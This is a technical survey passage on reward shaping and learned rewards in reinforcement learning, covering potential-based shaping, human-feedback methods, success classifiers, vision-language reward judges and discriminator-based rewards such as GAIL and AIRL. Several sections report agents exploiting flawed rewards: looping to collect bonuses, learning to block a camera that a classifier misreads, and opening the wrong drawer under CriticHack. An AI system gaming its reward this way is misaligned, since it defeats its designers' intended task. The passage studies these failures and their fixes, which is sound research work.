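When γ is below 1, a step in the right direction can also earn a negative shaping reward if it raises the potential only slightly. In the 21-cell corridor, with a potential of the cell number divided by 20 and γ = 0.9, moving right from cell 12 earns 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.6 = −0.015. Moving left earns −0.105, so moving right still earns more. But if all value estimates start at 0, the first move right lowers the estimate for "right" below that of an action the agent has not yet tried.

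*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping, but that the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how strongly the designer weighted them. The theory would predict this, because a potential multiplied by any constant is still a valid potential, whereas an ordinary bonus can outweigh the task reward if it is large enough.

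### Potentials that change during training

The proof above assumes a fixed potential, but a designer may want to revise it as the agent learns. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) show that this leaves the goal unchanged if the added reward uses each state's potential from the time the agent visited it. Suppose a state's potential is 3 when the agent arrives and rises to 5 before the agent leaves. The added reward on leaving must still subtract 3, so that the sum cancels as before. A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a starting estimate, because a starting estimate cannot include later revisions.

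An experiment tested the limits of this result by giving an agent in a maze a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. In another condition, the random potentials tended to be higher farther from the goal. Both kinds of potential slowed learning, but the agent still eventually found the best route, which takes 41 steps. So an agent can learn the best route even while the potential keeps changing.

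Modern training programs can break the cancellation in less obvious ways. A program that replays stored rewards may add a state's potential under one version of Φ and subtract it under another. Clipping large rewards can reduce the amount added on arriving at a state more than the amount subtracted on leaving it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay, learned value networks and reward normalisation among the features that determine whether the guarantee holds in practice.

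### Bonuses that depend on the past

Novelty rewards such as PEBBLE's do not fit the original rule, because the bonus for reaching a state depends on everything the agent has done before. They can also distract the agent. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that earned rewards for situations it could not predict and became stuck watching a screen of random images.

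One solution extends the idea of a potential to functions of the agent's whole history. In the simplest form, the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when it loses the accumulated total. Without discounting, an agent that received novelty bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would lose 0.9 at the last step. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the underlying condition that, at every step, the expected difference between the discounted final potential and the current one must not depend on the action the agent takes at that step. Converting a bonus in this way also requires that the bonus not depend on future actions. This rules out most "empowerment" rewards, which reward the agent for keeping its options open.

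In two small grid environments, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. But like any shaping that cancels by the end of the episode, it gives two failed attempts the same total reward.

A method from 2015 seemed to convert any ordinary reward function into one that could be added without changing the goal. According to Forbes and colleagues, other researchers found in 2022 that the method ensured only that the first action of an episode was right, and later actions could be wrong. Those researchers proposed gradually reducing the added reward to zero during training instead.

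### Human feedback as an added reward

People who watch an agent can also supply the added reward. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person rates the agent's behaviour with a number. Later versions combined these ratings with the environment's own reward and needed far less experience to learn. Deep TAMER extended the approach to video-game images, but learned only from the ratings and not from the game's score.

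*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) combines human labels with the game score in Bowling and Skiing, two Atari games that ordinary agents play badly. A person watches recorded play and marks individual actions and states as good or bad, or skips them. A neural network with several output branches learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns a bonus only when the branches agree closely enough. The bonus is 0.2 for taking the action the network rates highest, plus 0.1 for reaching a state it rates as good.

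Before the main training, the person labelled 100 episodes of random play, starting with the highest-scoring ones. This produced 500 labels in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing. Across all the experiments, the ratio of "good" to "bad" labels was about one to five. Such labels may suit a cold start better than comparisons do. Comparing two failed clips often results in a tie, but even a random player sometimes makes the right move, and a person can label that move "good".

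In Bowling the agent averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert, while a standard agent without human help averaged 70.5. But Deep TAMER had reached about 180, so most of the advantage probably came from the human feedback and little from adding the game score. In Skiing the agent matched the expert and did better than a policy that only followed the network's predictions.

The bonuses in this system are not differences in potential, so the agent could learn to collect them in a loop instead of playing for points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.3 at every step forever is worth 30, while a clipped game reward is worth at most 1 when it arrives. Xiao and colleagues expected this risk early in training and reduced it by adding a penalty whenever the screen barely changed between steps. The penalty worked in both games, but it would not penalize a longer loop through varied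 scenes, such as the bicycle's. They suggest converting the network's output into a potential, which would be simple for labels on states. Labels on actions would need a potential that also depends on the action, and the agent would then have to add this potential back when choosing an action.

All this assumes an original reward whose optimal policy should be preserved. But in most of the preference-based systems described earlier, the learned reward replaces the task's reward during training. Adding a potential-based term to the learned reward would preserve its optimal policy, even if that policy is bad.

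### Whether feedback is reward or advice

The risk of loops in FRESH suggests that people who praise an action may not mean to give a reward at all. Rewards add up over time, so the agent will look for ways to earn more of them. Someone who says "good" when the agent turns right may only mean that right was the correct choice there. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) likewise separates work that uses human feedback as a reward from work that uses it as a policy, or suggestions about what to do.

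*Policy shaping* takes the second view, treating each label as evidence about which action the person considers best in that state. Praise changes the agent's choice in that state but adds no reward, so the agent gains nothing extra by repeating a praised action.

Another method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. This fits a teacher who praises improvement and stops once the agent has learned. In the corridor, such a teacher might give +1 for the first few moves to the right and 0 once the agent always moves right. If the program treats this feedback as reward, the correct move no longer brings a reward and the agent may unlearn it. COACH would treat the 0 as an advantage of zero and leave the policy unchanged.

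FRESH offers some support for treating feedback as advice. In Bowling, labels on actions alone worked almost as well as labels on both actions and states, while labels on states alone did not lead to high scores. But advice by itself can limit an agent to what its teacher knows. In Skiing, adding feedback to the game's score let the agent improve on the policy learned from feedback alone. It seems safer to read a label on a single action as advice, as long as the task's own reward can still override it.

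### Building the potential from the agent's own estimates

Designing a good potential takes knowledge of the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. The potential improves as the estimates do. Adding the method to a value-based program requires changing one line of code.

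They prove that learning converges to values with the same best actions if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, the discount factor in their Atari experiments. The proof does not cover those experiments, which used values of η from 0.5 to 10, about a hundred times the limit or more. At η = 2, the proof's bound would allow one round of updates to magnify differences between estimates almost fivefold.

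The method often worked anyway. The experimenters trained agents on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. The game-by-game figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they use whichever non-zero η scored best in each game, and the best of six settings will often beat a single baseline by chance.

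Some of the gain may also come simply from a higher learning rate. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a basic form of value learning, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. Setting η = 2 would therefore triple the learning rate. The equivalence is not exact for the algorithm in the Atari tests, where shaping also penalises large differences between the values of actions.

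This kind of potential cannot end a cold start in which the agent has received no reward. The agent's value estimates then reflect only the random initial weights of its network, so multiplying them by η adds no information about where the reward is. The method can spread information from the first successes more quickly, but the agent needs another way to achieve those successes.

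## Rewards from a classifier of task success

An agent that has never finished a task has no successes to learn from, but a person can supply pictures of the finished task before training starts. A *success classifier* is a model, usually a neural network, that learns from such examples to estimate the probability that a state is a success. The agent's reward comes from that probability.

### Examples of the outcome instead of rankings

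A preference model learns from rankings of the agent's own attempts, so it can learn little while all the attempts are equally bad. A success classifier can be trained even then, because its examples of success do not have to come from the agent. If a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, a person can put the mug there by hand and photograph it with the robot's camera, without demonstrating the pushing. Examples of failure are easy to collect because an untrained robot almost always fails.

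A success classifier also outputs the probability that the task is done, so a program can use it to decide when to end an episode. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide such a probability, because comparisons determine only the difference between two rewards.

However, a success classifier suits fewer tasks than human comparisons do. People taught simulated robots to do backflips by comparing clips, but a classifier that judges single images would struggle with this task, because a robot that has just landed a backflip looks much like one that never jumped.

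### Why the reward is a logarithm

Suppose one classifier for the eleven-cell corridor multiplies the odds of success by *e*, about 2.7, for each cell closer to the goal. A second, sharper classifier recognises cell 10 perfectly and gives every other cell a one-in-a-million probability of success.

| Cell | Gradual classifier | Its logarithm | Sharp classifier | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
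| 0 | 0.0003 | −8.0 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | −7.0 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 9 | 0.73 | −0.3 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 10 | 0.88 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |

With the gradual classifier, a step from cell 0 to cell 1 raises the probability by only 0.0006 but raises its logarithm by 1. The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities, and an agent early in training spends nearly all its time in states where the probability is small. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) observe in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as an agent approaches its goal. Using them as the reward lets two failed attempts earn different rewards, whereas an outcome reward gives all failed attempts the same reward.

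This reward is not a difference of potentials, so it may change which policy is best. A log-probability is never positive, so an agent cannot build up a large total by going in circles, as the bicycle did. But an agent may end an episode early, if the task allows it, to stop collecting negative rewards.

Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, an agent that maximises the sum of its log-probabilities of success maximises the chance that the success event happens at *every* step. This suits balancing a pole better than reaching a place. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) derives an alternative that maximises the chance of success on *at least one* step. Suppose one two-step attempt has success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. The first is better under the "every step" rule (0.25 against 0.09), and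 the second is better under the "at least one" rule (0.91 against 0.75). When a simulated arm had to throw a block at a target, the block's closest distance to the target was 0.25 under the "at least one" rule and 0.36 under the "every step" rule, although the average distances were about the same.

### When the classifier is too accurate

The sharp classifier in the table gives the same reward in every cell except the goal. This is the original sparse reward, shifted and rescaled, so it gives an untrained agent no guidance toward the goal.

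Real classifiers can come close to this extreme. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a maze in which the agent starts in the top left corner and the success examples lie at the bottom right. Any boundary between the two corners classifies the data correctly, so a fully trained network may learn a sharp boundary and give almost no reward on the starting side. *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) points out that telling success from failure is easier than succeeding, especially early on, when the policy's states look nothing like the goal. A classifier's boundary therefore tends to be sharpest during a cold start, when the agent most needs a reward that increases gradually.

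Designers can deliberately smooth the classifier's output. Singh and colleagues use *mixup*, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. If a blend is 70% a success image and 30% a failure image, its label is 0.7, so the network learns to output intermediate values. Sharma and colleagues combine mixup with random image cropping and a limit on how abruptly the network's output can change.

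Blurring can also mislead the agent. Li and colleagues found that two common methods, penalising large weights and stopping training early, created false reward peaks in the maze. In one test, a standard classifier rewarded straight-line closeness to the successful states, and the agent got stuck.

Their own remedy makes the classifier admit uncertainty about unfamiliar states. To score a state, the program considers two versions of the classifier, one trained with that state added as a success and one with it added as a failure. If $p_1$ is the first version's probability of success and $p_0$ is the second version's probability of failure, the reward is

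$$r(s) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_0}$$

For a state unlike anything in the data, either version can fit the added label, so the reward is about 0.5. If the data contain many failures like it, the first version gives success only a low probability, and the reward is low. If the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, the reward for a state that is not among the success examples is exactly 1/(*N* + 2), where *N* is the number of earlier visits to that state. The reward falls from 0.5 before the first visit to 0.1 after eight visits and 0.01 after 98.

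In that simple case the reward is only a novelty bonus. A neural network also generalises between similar states, so unvisited states that resemble the success examples get a higher reward than other unvisited states. Retraining two classifiers for every state would take too long, so Li and colleagues train one network to approximate both classifiers after a single update. In simulated mazes and robot tasks, the method learned faster than a standard classifier with a separate novelty bonus. Novelty alone does not explain this result, because the method did much worse when the success examples were removed from its training.

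### Exploiting a fixed classifier

A gradual classifier can still be wrong about states unlike its training data. Suppose the training set for the mug task contains photographs of the mug on the coaster and photographs from random arm movements, but none of the arm blocking the camera's view of the mug. If the classifier gives such an image a high probability of success, the policy will learn to block the camera. Frozen preference models failed in the same way in the Atari experiments.

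According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier is safe from this kind of exploitation only if its negative examples cover the whole range of possible states. Nobody can collect such a set in advance when the states are camera images.

The method of Fu and colleagues, known as VICE, collects the negatives during training instead:

1. The user supplies examples of success.
2. The policy acts, and the program labels all the states it visits as failures.
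3. The classifier trains to tell the success examples from the policy's states.
4. The policy trains on the new reward, and the process returns to step 2.

If the policy finds an image that the classifier mistakes for a success, that image soon appears many times among the failures but never among the successes, so its reward falls. Real successes also get labelled as failures once the policy starts to achieve them, but similar states appear among the success examples, so the classifier's best output for them is between the two labels. Adversarial imitation trains a policy against a classifier in a similar way to copy whole demonstrations.

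VICE's classifier also takes account of the policy's own action probabilities. Its output has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where *p* is what the network learns and π is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which simplifies to log *p* − log π. The first term rewards likely success, and the second rewards actions that the policy rarely takes, which keeps its behaviour varied.

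Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose negative examples came from a random policy, and with a true binary reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs with the "every step" rule.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
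| Ant, a four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on all three tasks. The ant starts 3 metres from its goal, so training with the fixed classifier hardly moved it closer. On Ant and Pusher, VICE also did better than the true reward, even though the true reward is never wrong. This is probably because the learned reward rose as the agent approached the goal. On Pusher, VICE worked about as well as a hand-written reward that used the exact position of the block.

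The true reward worked better than the classifier's reward in the maze, which is small enough that an agent can probably find the goal by chance. When there is no cold-start problem to solve, the classifier's errors do harm without any benefit to offset it. The Ant result is less certain than the Pusher result, because the distances under the true reward varied widely between Ant runs, with a standard deviation of 1.35.

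Even when VICE works, it can need more samples than a good hand-written reward. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to reposition an object. The hand needed about 700,000 samples to reach a set accuracy with VICE, compared with 200,000 with a reward based on the object's true position.

### Asking about the likeliest successes

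VICE needs many success examples because its classifier can memorise a small set. It also originally used a policy-gradient method that required millions of steps. Singh and colleagues replaced that method with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience. They also had the robot collect extra labels by showing a person one image at regular intervals and asking whether it shows success.

The program asks about whichever image since the last question the classifier rates most likely to show a success. Asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain is more common but worked less well. The policy is trained to reach high-rated states, so a wrongly high rating does more damage than uncertainty elsewhere. A "yes" adds a new success example, and a "no" corrects a rating that was too high. VICE already counts every visited state as a failure, so only the "yes" answers add to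 its data.

The team tested four versions on a real robot arm that received only camera images. Each task began with 80 images of success, and the success rates come from ten trials per task.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
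| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the images the robot collected. The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one. If a single goal image had defined the task, the robot would have had to use the same slot every time.

Singh and colleagues prefer labels to comparisons partly because a person may find all the early attempts equally undesirable. The person would then call any comparison a tie, but could still label each attempt "not a success". If the classifier gave an image a 90% chance of success, that label produces a correction of 0.9. On the same scale, used earlier for preference labels, a tie between two clips with nearly equal scores produced a correction of 0.0025. If the classifier already rates every image near zero, the label changes it very little.

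The paper also compares its 25 to 75 questions with the roughly one thousand comparisons in the 2017 preference study. This overstates the method's advantage, since the method also received 80 success images per task and the 2017 tasks were different.

### HIL-SERL and the return to a sparse reward

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a leading system for training real robots that again uses a fixed classifier. Each task has its own classifier, trained on roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which an operator collects in about five minutes by steering the robot by remote control. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images. While the robot trains, the classifier gives a reward of 1 when it judges the task complete and 0 otherwise, and isn't used for gradual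 guidance.

A classifier with 95% accuracy can still reward failed attempts. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the images that show failure and its errors were independent, a failed attempt with 100 images would have a 63% chance of earning at least one false reward. To reduce these errors, the operator may collect extra examples of the images that the classifier gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which also uses automatic detectors as sparse rewards, adds another safeguard by having one detector confirm a grasp only after it has detected the object in the closed gripper five times in a row.

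HIL-SERL relies on people to get through the cold start. The operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from stored human data. While the robot practises, the operator can take over with a hand controller, correct a mistake and return control. Corrections are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success, because the value network then overestimates how well the policy would do alone.

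Their tests on three tasks show how much depends on this help:

| Task | No human help | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The full system reached 100% success on all the tasks, mostly within 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation learning, with a comparable amount of demonstration and correction on most tasks, averaged 49.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore helped a great deal once the system had begun to succeed.

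Fixed classifiers failed on all three of the 2019 tasks but worked here, probably because the operator chose the failures deliberately, the human data kept the policy near familiar states, and someone was watching for odd behaviour. The two studies suggest that a fixed classifier can recognise success well enough even when it is a poor guide to achieving it.

### Vision-language models as judges

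Training a separate classifier for each task takes data and effort, so researchers now also use vision-language models. The same model can assess many tasks from a video and a written instruction. Some models classify each attempt as a success or failure, while others estimate how much of the task the robot has completed.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language model to give each episode either a binary verdict or a progress score, and compared the two in three simulated tasks. The learned progress scores, whether continuous or in five grades, worked nearly as well as the true reward, but the binary verdict did much worse. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

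Most recordings of robots show success, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from. Lee and colleagues created such examples by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions or cutting the videos short. Their two models ranked first and fourth of 22 in a test on 2,831 real-robot episodes. Rewards from the larger model also trained a real robot better than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though not as well as rewards from people.

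A single score for the whole episode cannot show where an attempt went wrong. DenseReward, a model by Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), scores progress from 0 to 1 throughout the episode. Its training data include simulated attempts with collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects, where the score rises until the mistake and then falls. The table shows the average error of four models.

| Model | All test data | Real-robot recordings (DROID) | Simulated tasks (LIBERO) |
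|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | 0.293 | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.521 | 0.468 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.230 | 0.484 | 0.431 |
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.259 | 0.044 |

Leaving failures out of the training data raised DenseReward's overall error from 0.081 to 0.131. The test favours DenseReward because it was trained on the same kinds of labels that the test uses. Its error on the real-robot recordings is still large. A model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25 if true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

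Fang and colleagues added these scores to a task-completion signal. On a real robot, the reward at each step was −1 plus the score. This sum is never positive before the task is complete, so the robot gains nothing by staying in a high-scoring position. The success rate rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. With ten trials per policy, those gains are only two and three extra successes, which could be due to chance. Both runs also started from a pretrained policy, so they provide little evidence about learning from random behaviour.

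Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, trained policies from scratch. They argue that vision-language models are better at answering yes-or-no questions than at estimating progress, but their experiments show that even the yes-or-no answers can be unreliable. When asked whether a robot had closed a tap, the model was right 42% of the time from the current image alone and 100% of the time when it also had reference images. In another test, with the robot's arm far from where an expert's would be, the model rejected 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures, so its answers did not help distinguish them.

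One system generates a video of what a successful attempt might look like from the current starting position. If no image from the real attempt is close to the end of that video, the attempt earns no success reward and the system does not run the success classifier. Otherwise, the classifier judges only the closest image. Successes are rare early in training, so the agent also earns an exploration reward for following the generated video.

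With both rewards, the method outperformed five vision-language reward models on 12 simulated tasks and three real ones. This is compatible with *RoboReward*'s finding that progress scores work better than binary success labels, because Liu and colleagues also use a gradual reward to guide the untrained policy, though they derive it from the generated video rather than from the model's success label.

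Without such precautions, false positives can ruin training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the vision-language model's reward kept rising although the agent never succeeded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can also lead a model to give contradictory judgements of the same attempt.

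An older and simpler kind of reward measures how closely an image matches a written goal, using a network that represents both as lists of numbers. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, describe these rewards as noisy and sensitive to small visual changes. They retrain the network on facts about the task that need no labels, such as that a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left should earn the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. Retraining reduced the error, measured as distance from the true reward, from 0.43 to 0.28 in pole balancing but only from 0.34 to 0.31 in a robot reaching task. The models had first trained on the true reward until they could partly solve each task, so the experiments did not begin from a cold start.

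### Failures that look like progress

A classifier's average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

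Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. A designer who checked only that figure and the robot's success rate would have missed the problem.

Wrong-drawer failures became more common because they scored well above the average attempt. With a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal update multiplies the frequency of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received its group's average reward and β were 1, successes would rise from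 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even when the reward model scores them below successes. This is more likely with a weak starting policy, because its many low-scoring failures pull down the average.

Before training, the designer can therefore run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of the suspicious failures with that of the attempts they could replace. This check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It predicted correctly in all nine of the paper's studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

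Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction does not mention back in its original place, renders the images again and scores the new images with Robometer instead. The wrong drawer, which is already partly open when an attempt begins, then appears as it did at the start, so opening it further earns no reward. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true completion signal.

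The same pattern appeared when the trained policies ran on a real robot arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. After training in simulation, it did so in 24.2% of trials with the ordinary Robometer reward and 10.8% with the repaired reward. The repair requires a simulator during training because software alone cannot put real objects back where they were and photograph the scene again.

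## Rewards from a discriminator between good and poor behaviour

A *discriminator* estimates whether a step looks more like good behaviour or more like the policy's own attempts, while a success classifier estimates whether a state shows the finished task. When a robot that has to put a mug on a coaster reaches for the mug, an accurate success classifier gives that step a low score because the mug is not on the coaster yet. A discriminator can give it a high score because good attempts usually include such a step and clumsy ones usually don't. Its reward can therefore rank two failed attempts. However, a discriminator needs examples of good behaviour throughout the task, whereas a success classifier needs only pictures of the result.

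### A ratio of visit frequencies

A discriminator trains on two collections of steps, one good and one poor, and its output *D* is the estimated probability that a step came from the good one. Suppose a particular step makes up a fraction $w^+$ of the good collection and $w^-$ of the poor one, and training draws equally from both. That step then contributes

$$w^+ \log D + w^- \log (1-D)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. The slope with respect to *D* is zero when $w^+/D = w^-/(1-D)$, so the best output is $D = w^+/(w^+ + w^-)$, and

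$$\frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{w^+}{w^-}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio can serve as a reward. It is positive for steps more common in good behaviour, negative for steps more common in poor behaviour, and zero for steps equally common in both. The program does not need to estimate either frequency separately, which would be very hard with camera images.

Suppose the mug robot can be in only two states, near the mug or away from it:

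| | Near the mug | Away from the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in good attempts | 80% | 20% |
| Share of steps in poor attempts | 10% | 90% |
| Best output *D* | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Ratio *D*/(1 − *D*) | 8 | 0.22 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 2.08 | −1.50 |

If training drew nine poor steps for every good one, each ratio would be nine times smaller and each reward 2.2 lower. This shift would not change which policy is best if all episodes were equally long, but it might if the agent could end an episode early.

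### Imitating an expert

The idea of using a discriminator as a reward comes from imitation learning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which uses an expert's demonstrations as the good collection and the policy's latest attempts as the poor one. The discriminator and the policy take turns to train. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator to fool a discriminator. The generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator, but GAIL's policy receives only a reward, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains.

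Alternating between training the discriminator and training the policy keeps the policy from overdoing what the discriminator rewards. If the rewards in the table stayed fixed, the robot would get the most reward by staying near the mug all the time. But if it spent 95% of its steps there, a retrained discriminator would give that state a log ratio of −0.17 and the other state 1.39, which would push the policy back towards the other state. Once the policy visits every state as often as the expert does, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 everywhere, and every step gets the same reward.

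GAIL can overcome a cold start if an expert supplies the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon trained policies from random weights, and on the harder simulated robots these almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a humanoid they matched the expert, while supervised copying of the same demonstrations never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. However, GAIL needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

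GAIL's final discriminator is useless as a reward for training another agent, because it outputs 0.5 for everything. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which recovers a reusable reward. AIRL uses the log ratio as its reward and builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator, as VICE later did with success examples. It also splits what the discriminator learns into a reward for each state and a potential-based shaping term. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the learned state reward ideally equals the true reward plus a constant. AIRL imitated experts about as well as GAIL in the original environment and much better after the environment changed.

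### Turning the ratio into a reward

Researchers have proposed several formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare four of them. Applied to the mug example, where ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio, they give:

| Method | Reward | Near the mug | Away from the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
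| AIRL | ℓ | 2.08 | −1.50 |
| GAIL | −log(1 − *D*) | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| GAIL-heuristic | log *D* | −0.12 | −1.70 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ × *D*/(1 − *D*) | −16.6 | 0.33 |

The sign of the reward matters when episodes can vary in length. GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent can earn more by delaying the end of an episode, even if finishing is the goal. The reward log *D* is always negative, so it can encourage an agent to end an episode early, and so can a success classifier's log-probabilities. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this problem, which it calls reward bias.

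FAIRL penalises steps that the expert takes much more often than the policy does. Its supporters argue that the policy will then spread gradually towards the expert's behaviour. In this example, though, the penalty would at first keep the robot away from the mug, so FAIRL seems a poor choice for a cold start.

Chirra and colleagues also had a language model combine and modify the four formulas. They trained a policy with each new formula and kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the expert's behaviour. The best formula outperformed all four originals in environments not used in the search, but it has no convergence guarantee.

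### Success visitation matching

Many tasks have no expert to imitate, but an outcome reward can sort the agent's own attempts into good and poor. Tsao and colleagues use this in a method called *success visitation matching*, in which successful episodes form the good collection and failed episodes the poor one. The reward for each step is

$$r(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}\right)$$

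where $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, λ is the weight of the added reward, and the clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. In the main simulated experiments λ was 0.05. With that weight, the mug robot would gain 0.10 for each step near the mug and lose 0.08 for each step away from it.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. If there is a pretrained policy, it attempts the task 20 times, and the program sorts the episodes by outcome.
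2. The discriminator trains on the two collections.
3. The current policy makes one more attempt, and the program adds it to the matching collection.
4. The discriminator trains on the enlarged collections, the policy trains on the updated reward, and the process returns to step 3.

The paper prints the discriminator's objective as "arg min", but the solution it gives maximises the expression. Minimising it would train the discriminator to score successes near 0 and failures near 1.

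Success visitation matching differs from GAIL mainly in keeping the policy's successful episodes out of the poor collection. GAIL puts everything the policy does in that collection. Suppose the mug robot now succeeds half the time, so half its steps follow the good pattern in the first table and half follow the poor one. The gap between the log ratios of the two states would shrink from 3.58 to 1.59 under GAIL but stay at 3.58 under success visitation matching.

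An ablation confirms that this separation helps. On a simulated task of moving a can, the experimenters replaced part of the poor collection with successful episodes. The more they replaced, the more slowly the agent learned.

### Why the best policy stays the best

Tsao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the success rate. The result holds for any positive λ and β and any set of recorded episodes. The proof assumes that the program estimates $w^+$ and $w^-$ by counting visits at each step number, and that any step missing from the good collection gets the lowest possible reward, −λβ.

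The proof shows that the agent can never gain by giving up a success it could still reach. In a deterministic environment, if an action makes success impossible, no recorded success can contain that action at that point or any of the steps that follow, so all of these steps earn −λβ. If the agent instead keeps success possible and goes on to finish, it earns at least −λβ on every step, plus 1 for finishing.

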